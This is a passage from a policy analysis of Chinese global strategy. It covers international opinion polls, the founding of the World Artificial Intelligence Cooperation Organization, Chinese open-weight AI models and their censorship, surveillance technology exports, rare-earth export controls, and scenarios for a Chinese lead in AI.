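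In the twenty of these countries surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 32% to 46%. An American lead of 26 points became a Chinese lead of 10, and about three-fifths of that swing came from the American decline. *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability* (Huang, 2026) is therefore right to attribute the result more to Washington's loss of appeal than to a Chinese surge. Without China's gain, however, the United States would have kept a narrow lead. In Canada, China gained more than the United States lost, rising from 14% to 44% while the American figure fell from 57% to 33%.

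The timing suggests that the slogan did little to cause this improvement. Xi had announced three of his four initiatives by March 2023, yet China's median rating rose by only one point over the following year. Almost all the increase came in 2025 and 2026, after Trump's return to office, so some of the new approval may be a reaction to Washington. Fading memories of the pandemic probably helped too. Silver, Schulman and colleagues (2026), in *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally*, note that opinion of China was near historic lows in many countries at the start of the decade.

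Xi is also much less popular than China. Around half or more of the public had confidence in him to do the right thing in world affairs in only 11 of 37 countries. In Mexico, 59% liked China and 35% had confidence in Xi. If the slogan were driving China's popularity, we might expect Xi to be more popular, since his name is attached to it.

### Reliable, but not hands-off

In 17 middle-income countries, Pew asked questions that come close to the slogan's promises. The figures are medians.

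| View of the country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **A reliable partner** | 49% | 69% |
| **Considers the interests of countries like ours** | 42% | 57% |
| **Contributes to global peace and stability** | 40% | 58% |
| **Interferes in other countries' affairs** | 75% | 45% |

China does better than the United States on every question, which supports Beijing's claim to offer an alternative to American leadership. But in some countries, most respondents still said that China interferes in other countries' affairs. In Sri Lanka, 68% said this and 86% called China a reliable partner, so at least half of respondents must have said both. The same is true in Kenya, where the figures were 63% and 88%.

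These people like dealing with China but don't believe its promise of non-interference. They may like the roads, the trade or the prices, or may be comparing China with the United States. Others object more to interference. Southeast Asian respondents who expected relations with China to improve were asked what could spoil their good impression of it, and they most often named Chinese interference in their country's domestic affairs.

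Silver and colleagues find that people in richer countries tend to have a lower opinion of China, although Singapore, the richest country in the survey, is an exception, with 73% viewing China favourably. So Beijing's message is received best in the developing countries whose votes it needs at the UN.

### Do governments follow their publics?

Hass finds no real swing towards China in Europe, the Middle East or East Asia, despite the damage Trump has done to America's image. Together with the Pew results, this suggests a gap between what people think and what their governments do, though its size varies by region.

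In East Asia, public opinion and government policy closely match. Only 11% of Japanese and 28% of South Koreans had a favourable view of China, and the United States was much more popular in both countries and in the Philippines. Japan and the Philippines have raised their defence spending and moved closer to Washington as their disputes with Beijing have worsened. These disputes probably explain both the opinions and the policies.

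China was ahead of the United States in most of the European countries surveyed, including Germany (33% to 27%) and France (36% to 27%). But most people in these countries have stopped liking America without coming to like China. Hass adds that Europeans resent China's support for Russia's war and the surge in Chinese exports. A European government could therefore keep its distance from Beijing without defying its voters.

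Pew surveyed none of the Gulf monarchies, so there we can judge only by what governments do. Even if China were very popular there, those governments would still doubt its protection, because a ruler who fears Iranian missiles needs air defences, which China isn't offering.

Cambodia has the opposite gap between government and public opinion. Its government is one of Beijing's closest partners, yet 61% of the Cambodians in the ISEAS survey would choose the United States if ASEAN had to take a side. Public opinion is a poor guide to which side a government is on, but it can still limit what governments do, for instance by making it harder for an unpopular United States to recruit partners for sanctions against China.

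### Popularity and purpose

We can't infer Beijing's intentions from polls in Kenya or Spain. A government with limited aims would welcome foreign approval as much as one that wanted to dominate, and people who approve of China have no special knowledge of its plans.

Even an unpopular slogan may be part of a serious plan, because states can defer to China out of dependence or fear. In the ISEAS survey, 56% of respondents named China as Southeast Asia's most influential economic power, and 40% named it as the region's most influential political and strategic power. Far fewer trusted it to uphold international law. That combination of influence and worry would be enough for the looser kind of hegemony that Rolland describes. If foreigners dislike the slogan, Beijing can reword it, as it did with "destiny", without changing its aim.

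The surveys raise a difficulty for the view that the slogan is *only* a way to impress foreigners. China has promoted it for more than a decade, yet China's popularity abroad seems to depend on other things. Officials may overestimate the slogan's effect, or they may aim it largely at people in China, whom neither survey covered.

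## Evidence from China's AI diplomacy and AI exports

Foreigners seem to judge China largely by what it builds and sells, and AI is a growing part of that. Since 2023 Beijing has applied the slogan's themes to AI, first in a declaration, then in a UN resolution and an action plan, and in July 2026 in a treaty founding an international organization in Shanghai. Chinese companies have given away capable AI models and sold surveillance systems to foreign governments. Companies and diplomats don't always want the same thing, so it is useful to check the diplomacy against the exports.

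### From a declaration to a treaty

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. The Chinese text describes AI governance as a matter of the *mingyun* of all humanity, which the translators again turned into "future". The initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty, human control over AI and a larger voice for developing countries. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. This was a complaint about the United States, which had cut China off from the most advanced AI chips in 2022 and tightened its export controls the day before Xi spoke.

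China then raised the theme of equal access to AI at the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI "capacity-building", meaning training, technology and advice that help poorer countries use AI and develop their own. More than 140 states co-sponsored the resolution, which provides no money, and it passed without a vote. The United States supported it, just as China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March. The complaint about chips appears in the text in a milder form, as a call for a "non-discriminatory" business environment.

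Beijing followed up the resolution with a Group of Friends at the UN and a plan for ten training courses by the end of 2025. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation welcomed the resolution, the plan and the group in a joint statement on AI, which GMT8 Press (2025) summarizes. The English text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine of the ten member states, all except India. All nine have since signed the agreement on the new organization.

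Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan with it. Donald Trump had released his own plan for winning the AI race three days earlier, so Li could present China as the country that wanted to share. Xi took the proposal to the APEC summit in South Korea that November. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), he hoped it would supply "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards. When the government published its white paper on governance in June 2026, it was still preparing the organization and invited all parties to join.

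By then the UN had started its own work on AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a "global dialogue", with meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Xinhua reported that Iraq, speaking for the developing countries' Group of 77 and China, asked for sovereignty, fairness and transparency in the rules. So Beijing is not alone in demanding sovereignty in AI. But China was founding an organization alongside the UN's new bodies, even though it says the UN should be at the centre.

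### What WAICO is supposed to do

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and wants AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary omits the slogan but includes "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", which Beijing long used for the Belt and Road, and "people-centered", the name of one of the GGI's five principles. As at APEC, China seems to have kept its themes and dropped the phrase most likely to cause an argument.

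Xi opened the World AI Conference in the same city the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South" and a milestone in the history of AI. He also pledged more AI training for developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended both events and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, giving Beijing an endorsement it could quote.

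The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) lists three tasks for WAICO. The priority is capacity-building through training, joint research and exchanges between governments. WAICO will also match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects. The third task is to support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024.

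WAICO's work on technical standards may have more lasting effects than its courses. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing standards and making different systems work together among WAICO's main functions. If members adopted a common standard for hospital AI that Chinese engineers had mostly written around Chinese products, Chinese suppliers would find it easier to win contracts, and hospitals that had bought their systems would find it expensive to switch. But a good standard can also make switching easier, by letting buyers choose among suppliers that follow the same specification. The effect will depend on who writes the standards and whether companies outside China can easily meet them.

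CCTV also reports assurances that joining WAICO won't affect members' cooperation with other countries or place "unnecessary" restrictions on their development of AI. The first assurance should appeal to governments like Vietnam's that want good relations with both China and the United States. The second means that members give up little by joining, but also that WAICO is unlikely to restrain China. A government worried that Chinese companies were building dangerous systems could use WAICO to raise the matter, but probably not to do much more.

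### Votes, money and staff

According to CCTV, the agreement contains a decision procedure, an organizational structure and membership rules, but Chinese announcements haven't described the voting system, the budget or how members will choose the head of the secretariat. How much control Beijing has will depend on these details. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. CCTV's reference to "sovereign equality" suggests that WAICO's members will have equal votes or decide by consensus. Under either rule, Brazil or Indonesia could resist a Chinese proposal. China could still have a great deal of influence if it paid most of the costs, supplied most of the staff and hosted the headquarters.

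The organization isn't operating yet. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and promised to get the organization running and concentrate on practical help for the Global South, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). This suggests that China collects the ratifications as well as hosting the headquarters.

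### Who has joined and who has stayed out

The first signatories came almost entirely from the developing world and the former Soviet Union. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries. The Asian signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, and Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* adds Algeria and South Africa. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By 9 November, China counted 38 founding members.

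That is a small number compared with the endorsements Beijing claims for the GGI. A treaty requires a government to sign and ratify a text, and far fewer governments have been willing to do this than to praise an initiative. WAICO also attracted fewer founders than the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which had 57. Britain, France and Germany were among them, despite American advice not to join. The bank offered contracts and loans, which may explain why rich countries joined it. WAICO's number of founders is closer to that of the International Organization for Mediation, a Chinese-sponsored body in Hong Kong whose convention 33 countries signed in May 2025.

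Neither the United States nor any EU member was among the first 29 signatories. In September 2025, before WAICO existed, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the list of experts for the UN's panel. American officials instead want other countries to adopt American AI systems. Trump signed an order to promote such exports three days before Li proposed WAICO.

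The EU took a different position but also stayed away. It has its own AI Act, and in the August 2025 debate Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the UN's panel and dialogue, saying they would help developing countries in particular. A European government that wants to discuss AI with Beijing can therefore do so at the UN without strengthening a Chinese organization. The division isn't complete, since Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership.

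India is absent from the published lists of prominent signatories. It hosted its own global AI summit in February 2026 and has little interest in a Chinese claim to speak for the Global South. None of the named signatories recognizes Taiwan. If a country that does, such as Paraguay, applied to join WAICO, Beijing would have to choose between its promise of open membership and its position on Taiwan. We would learn more about WAICO from that choice than from its list of purposes.

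### Guey and colleagues' map of AI governance

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to establish where the organization stood among its rivals a month before the signing. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. They chose fifteen international instruments and institutions, including laws, declarations and organizations, and used public documents to code each for who may join, how much formal structure it has and what its text emphasizes.

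For the last question they gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A text that stresses only rights and safety gets −2, and one that stresses only the other three principles gets +3. They also scored formal machinery from 0 to 5, with a point for each of five features: a budget, a secretariat, a published charter, rules for voting and a clear definition of who is a member. Six of the fifteen cases show the range:

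| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WAICO, as proposed** | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| **China's 2023 initiative** | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| **UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics** | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| **The UN's dialogue and scientific panel** | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| **Global Partnership on AI** | States with shared values | −1.0 | 4 |
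| **EU AI Act** | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, is a group of mostly advanced economies whose members commit to human rights and democratic values. Guey and colleagues find that Western-led bodies generally select members by their values and concentrate on rights and safety. UN bodies are open to all countries, and their agendas fall between that focus and one that puts development first. BRICS and the African Union share WAICO's emphasis on development but limit who can join. In their account, WAICO would fill a gap because no established organization has open membership, applies no test of values and puts development first.

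This gap is less clear-cut than it looks because the formula adds three principles and subtracts only two. A text that fully endorsed all five would score +1, not zero. Broad declarations therefore tend to look more "Chinese" than narrow laws, even if they give rights and safety as much weight as the laws do. WAICO's score came from a founding statement, the broadest kind of text, while several Western scores came from detailed legal documents. UNESCO's recommendation, which is also open to every state, has a positive score. It differs from China's 2023 initiative by only half a point, the smallest change a coder can make to one principle.

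Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score some cases differently, and they haven't tested whether independent coders would agree. Their broader finding is more secure than the exact positions. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in their sample puts the global gap in AI capacity at the centre of its work, while six of the other seven cases do. China could therefore find members for WAICO by appealing to a grievance that already existed.

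The July agreement has made the formal score out of date. WAICO now has a signed charter, a list of founding members and a decision procedure, which should raise its score from 1 to 3 if the text of the agreement is public. The secretariat might add a fourth point once it exists. The budget would add a fifth, but the announcements include no figure for it. With 4 points, WAICO would match the Global Partnership's formal score, although it would still have no record of work.

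The signing gives less reason to change the other codings. Membership still seems open to any state, with no values test, as Guey and colleagues predicted. The orientation score might fall slightly, because WAICO's stated aims now include safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. If coders raised WAICO's safety score by half a point, its orientation score would drop to +1.5, the same as the 2023 initiative's.

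Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and that its membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership's. The first prediction has held and the second is roughly right, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both organizations, and Serbia hosted the Partnership's summit in December 2024. For those two governments at least, joining WAICO didn't mean leaving a Western camp. This fits the study's suggestion that WAICO may become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on positions before taking them to the UN.

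### Models that anyone can download

China has shared more AI through its companies than through its diplomacy. Many Chinese companies publish their models' "weights", the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights, run the model without asking its maker and adapt it to a local language or task. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, made this approach famous in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American reasoning systems of the time. Researchers at MIT and the software platform Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the months before and after that release, slightly more than American ones. Chinese companies also now make the strongest open-weight models.

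Chinese open-weight models are more useful to a university in Tanzania than a seminar. The university can run a capable model on its own machines, keep its data at home and go on using the model if relations with China deteriorate, because Beijing can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. This gives Chinese officials real evidence for describing Chinese AI as an international public good.

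But the slogan didn't lead Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Alibaba published the weights of its first Qwen models in August 2023, two months before Xi announced his AI initiative. Companies had commercial reasons, since free models attract developers, put pressure on American competitors that charge for access, and suit companies that lack the chips to run the models for customers worldwide. State support for open source may have encouraged them, but they could stop publishing weights if it no longer benefited them.

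Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026. This is less of a retreat from openness than it may seem as Chinese models become more competitive. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025 while giving away smaller models, and other leading Chinese laboratories still publish theirs. The company appears to be following an ordinary commercial strategy of selling its best product and using free ones as advertising. If several laboratories closed their best models within a few months, or if officials told them to, that would be stronger evidence of a change in policy.

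Beijing has the legal means to give such an order. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok by its Chinese owner, ByteDance. It could add advanced AI models to the same list. So far it has left the decision on weights largely to the companies, while wide use of Chinese models serves its interests and American models are still ahead.

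Computing equipment is different because a supplier can refuse to deliver more of it. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model, but the government withdrew her statement within a day. China has few advanced chips to spare, and American officials warn other countries against using them. Until that changes, it will be easier for Beijing to make foreign governments familiar with Chinese AI than dependent on it.

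### Censorship that travels with the model

Some of the output of Chinese models abroad reflects rules made for China. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that the content it generates upholds "core socialist values". The rules exempt services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so Beijing doesn't require a service in Nairobi to follow the Party's line on Taiwan. But training separate models for China and for other countries costs money, and a company that trains only one exports the model's political restrictions too.

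For a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. An American government laboratory, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The laboratory's parent department promotes American AI exports and so has an interest in that result, but Pan and Xu's findings are consistent with it.

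Users can remove much of this censorship if they have the weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's model that answered questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan. Most people won't do this. A company that builds a homework assistant on a Chinese model will probably test how well it handles mathematics and Swahili, but not what it says about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Pupils could then get Beijing's version of Chinese history from a local product with no Chinese branding.

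This could affect opinion more than state television does, since people choose to use an assistant and may not know where its answers come from. No study has measured this effect, and most users rarely ask about Chinese politics. The answers are also weak evidence of a foreign policy design, because Beijing wrote the rules behind them to protect the Party at home. The evidence would be stronger if regulators extended those rules to services sold only abroad, or if WAICO used its standards to ask members to make their models respect "core interests".

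### Surveillance systems

China's exports of surveillance AI began well before its AI diplomacy. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues assembled a database of international AI deals up to 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Chinese companies had made about 200 deals to export facial recognition, compared with fewer than 130 by American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy these systems from China, especially in years when they faced domestic unrest. The economists found no such bias in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies.

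If autocracies simply traded more with China, the same pattern should have appeared in other Chinese goods. The timing also suggests that governments bought the systems to control protest, though they may have wanted to fight crime as well. Imports coincided with declining institutions, but the study can't establish that the cameras weakened democracy, because a government that is already dismantling its courts might order cameras as part of the same effort.

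These figures are also weak evidence about the slogan. The data end in 2021, when the first of the global initiatives was just beginning. Chinese companies had an advantage because police in China bought many of their products and gave them access to huge collections of images, which improved the software. Foreign demand and a subsidized industry are enough to explain the sales without a plan to spread autocracy.

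Later evidence is more about internet control than cameras. In September 2025, journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to Fang Binxing, who helped design China's national internet filter. Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with systems that could inspect internet traffic, block websites and identify people using tools to evade censorship. Much of this is conventional network technology, but it collects data that AI can later analyse.

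Pakistan's censorship technology has come from Western companies as well as China. Amnesty International found that the country's new filter combined Geedge's technology with components from American and French companies, and that a Canadian company had supplied an earlier version. The government already wanted to censor when it turned to China, which it did after the Canadian company withdrew. China's help allowed it to keep censoring despite losing a Western supplier. That is valuable to an autocratic government even if nobody in Beijing encouraged it to censor.

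Chinese diplomacy also protects such sales from criticism. Both the 2023 initiative and WAICO emphasize sovereignty, and neither requires members to meet a human rights standard before buying surveillance systems. Beijing's police courses and trade fairs bring officials into contact with the companies that sell these systems. This does not prove that WAICO will promote surveillance, and its stated priorities are much broader. But a member that wanted the organization to restrict such exports would have to persuade China, the largest exporter, and many of its customers.

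### How the four readings fare

The branding reading is right about resources. Beijing has promised courses and conferences, the 2024 resolution came without money, and private companies, not the AI initiative, produced the free models. WAICO is harder to explain as a label because governments have signed a treaty and begun to ratify it, and they will have to hire staff and decide on standards. It would become a label only if it had no serious budget and merely listed members' existing projects, as the GDI often does.

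If the cooperative reading is right, China will share capable systems and accept limits on its own AI. Chinese companies have shared capable systems, whatever their motives, and Beijing has accepted some principles on limits. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in September 2024 China declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported, and WAICO promises members freedom from restrictions more clearly than it promises inspection. China also hasn't been ahead in AI, so it has never had to choose between keeping a lead and accepting limits.

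Selective revision predicts rules that protect state control, and the record contains many. They put sovereignty before individual rights, let countries join whatever their political system, and preserve the UN's formal place. But this reading also predicts that China will work through existing institutions, and in AI it has built a new one. Beijing can answer that the UN had no general organization for AI when Xi launched his initiative, so China wasn't replacing anything. That answer will be less convincing if WAICO starts writing standards that compete with those of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where China already has considerable influence.

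The decisive evidence for the Sinocentric reading would be a government losing access to Chinese AI because it defied Beijing. No such case is well documented. Open weights make it difficult to cut off access, and many WAICO members can still buy from American companies, although sanctions and export controls largely rule this out for Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran. However, China has restricted exports of rare earths and other goods to punish states in disputes over its core interests. Withholding cloud services, chips or maintenance of police systems would be a more effective form of such pressure than withholding models that anyone can copy, so Beijing would gain leverage if Chinese AI exports shifted from downloads to services.

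## What the record suggests about how Beijing would use an AI lead

China doesn't have an AI lead. The strongest models are American, the best Chinese ones are some months behind, and the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

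A single site can give a misleading picture of a country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap. But China is shorter of chips than of buildings or electricity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies make up part of the difference with American chips, some smuggled into China and others rented in Southeast Asia, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Anthropic is an American AI company that competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls on them.

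China could still take the lead if one of its laboratories found a much more efficient way to train models, if spies stole an American model, or if American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones didn't. Beijing has never been in that position, so any forecast of what it would do has to rely on what it says and does now.

### From slogan to conduct in three steps

To use the slogan as a guide to how China would behave with the best AI, we need three premises:

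1. The community of common destiny and its four initiatives reveal what Beijing wants.
2. Beijing will still want the same things when it is stronger.
3. An AI lead would remove the constraints that now keep Beijing from getting them.

The main objection to the first premise is that a government gives up little by pledging equality before it is strong enough to break the pledge. Scholars also disagree about what Chinese texts reveal, as Kang, Wong and Chan do with their critics in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026).

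Beijing's conduct is better evidence of what it values when it harms its other interests and Beijing repeats it anyway. China blocked Lithuanian goods over the name of a Taiwanese office, although this soured its relations with the rest of the EU. It has accepted similar harm over Taiwan under several leaders, so we can be fairly sure that it cares about Taiwan. The evidence for its other commitments is weaker. Beijing calls common prosperity a goal for all mankind, for example, but has kept its aid budget flat for years.

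Even when a government makes sacrifices, its conduct shows only what it wants under its current constraints. China's small aid budget could reflect indifference or slow growth at home. If AI made China much richer, Beijing's behavior would depend on which explanation is right.

China's past conduct gives mixed evidence on whether its preferences and promises last. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, Beijing promised that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after 1997. Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of mainland China's at the handover, but less than 3% by 2020. That year, after a year of mass protests, Beijing imposed a national security law that ended organized opposition in the city. Chinese officials say they have kept the promise, but few in the opposition would agree.

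China has not reopened its border settlement with Tajikistan, although Tajikistan now owes it a lot of money. Under the settlement, which Tajikistan ratified in 2011, China accepted about 1,000 of the roughly 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. The most obvious difference from the Hong Kong case is that Hong Kong's opposition challenged the Party's authority, while the dispute with Tajikistan was over land in the Pamir mountains. This suggests that Beijing's promises are least reliable where they conflict with its core interests.

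Those interests could also grow without formal change. The government's 2011 white paper on peaceful development listed China's core interests as sovereignty, security, territory, reunification, the political system, and "basic safeguards" for sustainable economic and social development. An official could argue that the last item already covers access to advanced chips.

The third premise exaggerates what a better model can do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a marginal advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination, and whether manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. China would still need foreign customers and still face American nuclear weapons. Its lead might also frighten other countries into working together against it. Anthropic argues that advanced AI will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials,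 so a lead in AI will become a lead in many other fields. That is plausible, but a chip factory takes years to build, and a rival might catch up in that time.

### Leads that China already has

China already dominates the supply of some goods, and how it has used that position is better evidence of how it would use an AI lead than its statements about AI. For example, China produces about 70% of the world's rare earths, according to Caixin Global's *China expands rare earth export controls tightening grip on global supply chain* (2025). These metals are used in the magnets of car motors, wind turbines and missiles.

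On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require a licence for each export shipment of seven of these metals. Licensing delays stopped parts of the car industry, as *China Issues First Batch of Expanded Rare-Earth Licenses* reports. China aimed the rule at Washington but applied it to all destinations. The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) describes the harm to European industries, and Indian companies ran short of magnets too. Some customers got relief early. Global Trade Alert, which records trade measures, lists reported licences for Volkswagen's magnet suppliers by 14 May.

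Beijing went further in October. The United States had just extended its trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which raised the number of affected Chinese firms from about 1,400 to an estimated 20,000, according to The Deep Dive's *Beijing Answers US Rule With Rare Earth Export Controls*. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* describes a rule, included in China's reply, that required foreign companies to get Chinese permission before selling certain rare-earth goods to each other, even outside China. Caixin Global reports that China would automatically refuse permission for defence uses and exempt humanitarian shipments.

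Three weeks later Beijing agreed to suspend the October controls for a year if Washington did the same with its ownership rule. The April licensing requirements stayed in force, according to China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?*, although selected customers later received one-year permits. In November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China also extended, for the same period, the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept a separate ban on sales to American military users.

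China retaliated, got a concession and kept the threat in reserve, which looks like hard bargaining with an equal. But the October rule also required third countries to ask Beijing for permission to trade with one another, three years after the GSI had condemned unilateral sanctions. Beijing got the idea from American rules on foreign-made chips, which had done much the same to others, but that precedent doesn't make the rule consistent with sovereign equality.

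In November 2025 Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow Japanese forces to act. China responded in January 2026 by banning exports of goods with military uses, including rare earths and magnets, to Japan's armed forces and to any other buyer that would strengthen them. The ban formally still allowed sales to civilian buyers, but a magnet maker often serves both civilian and military customers. Hass quotes Evan Medeiros, a former American official, who argues that Chinese policy is producing the coalitions in East Asia that it was designed to prevent.

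Japan had faced similar pressure in 2010. After it detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, rare-earth shipments from China stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan then invested in an Australian mine and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. Beijing used this kind of pressure again in 2026 even though it had seen Japan turn to other suppliers, so the issue evidently matters to it.

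COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of China supplying a scarce good widely. In May 2020, Xi promised that a Chinese vaccine would be a global public good. China exported doses on a large scale in early 2021, when the United States was still keeping nearly all of its own at home. By the end of that year, China said it had provided more than two billion doses to over 120 countries and international organizations. It sold most of them and donated a smaller share. Buyers included Chile, which is a democracy, and the Philippines, which had won a legal case against China over the South China Sea.

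China's vaccine supply still showed some signs of political conditions. In June 2021 Ukraine joined a statement at the UN Human Rights Council that asked China to let observers into Xinjiang, then withdrew its name two days later. Diplomats told the Associated Press that China had threatened to hold back at least 500,000 vaccine doses. Paraguay, which recognizes Taiwan, said intermediaries had offered it Chinese vaccines if it switched recognition to Beijing. Paraguay couldn't confirm that the intermediaries spoke for Beijing, and Beijing denied the allegation. Paraguay still received some Chinese doses, donated by Chile.

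In all three cases China sold to most of the world, including countries it disliked. When it refused or threatened to refuse, the reason was retaliation against American measures, military use, or Taiwan and Xinjiang. No government is known to have got better terms for endorsing the slogan. Selective revision explains this most easily, though the October 2025 rule shows that Beijing can claim authority over other countries' trade when provoked.

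In one respect, AI would give China more control than magnets or vaccines did. A customer can store magnets, and a vaccinated person stays vaccinated, but the supplier of an AI service can cut it off immediately and may see what users ask.

### If China had the best model for two years

Suppose a Chinese laboratory overtakes its American rivals in January 2029 and stays about six months ahead until the end of 2030. This lead is modest, because the rivals also have strong models and can resist. The table applies the earlier predictions to this case.

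| | Sinocentric order | Selective revision | Diplomatic branding | Cooperative order of equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to the model** | Loyal governments get it first, as a service that Beijing can cut off. | Most countries can buy it, except foreign armed forces and states in a dispute over core interests. | Companies sell to whoever pays, and officials list the sales under the GDI. | All countries get affordable access, including China's critics. |
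| **Standards** | Partners adopt Chinese specifications that make it expensive to change supplier. | International rules leave each state free to control its own AI and information. | There are many declarations, and companies follow whatever standards their customers want. | Countries write the rules together, and the rules also bind Chinese laboratories. |
| **Security tools for governments** | Police systems depend on Chinese maintenance and data links, which reward loyalty. | Any friendly government can buy them, without a human rights test. | Exports follow demand, as they did before the initiatives. | Sales come with safeguards that all sides have agreed. |
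| **Pressure over core interests** | Beijing uses access to AI to win more and more disputes, including some unrelated to core interests. | Beijing presses harder on Taiwan and its maritime claims, and little elsewhere. | Rivalry with Washington decides, and the slogan adds nothing. | Beijing doesn't use access to settle disputes. |

Chips would influence access as much as politics would. Even with the best model, China would have trouble finding enough chips to run it for hundreds of millions of foreign users, so it would have to ration access. Chinese companies and ministries would probably come first. Publishing the weights would solve the shortage, but American laboratories could then study the model and close the gap. A government that valued its lead would therefore probably keep the best model closed and let companies give away weaker ones.

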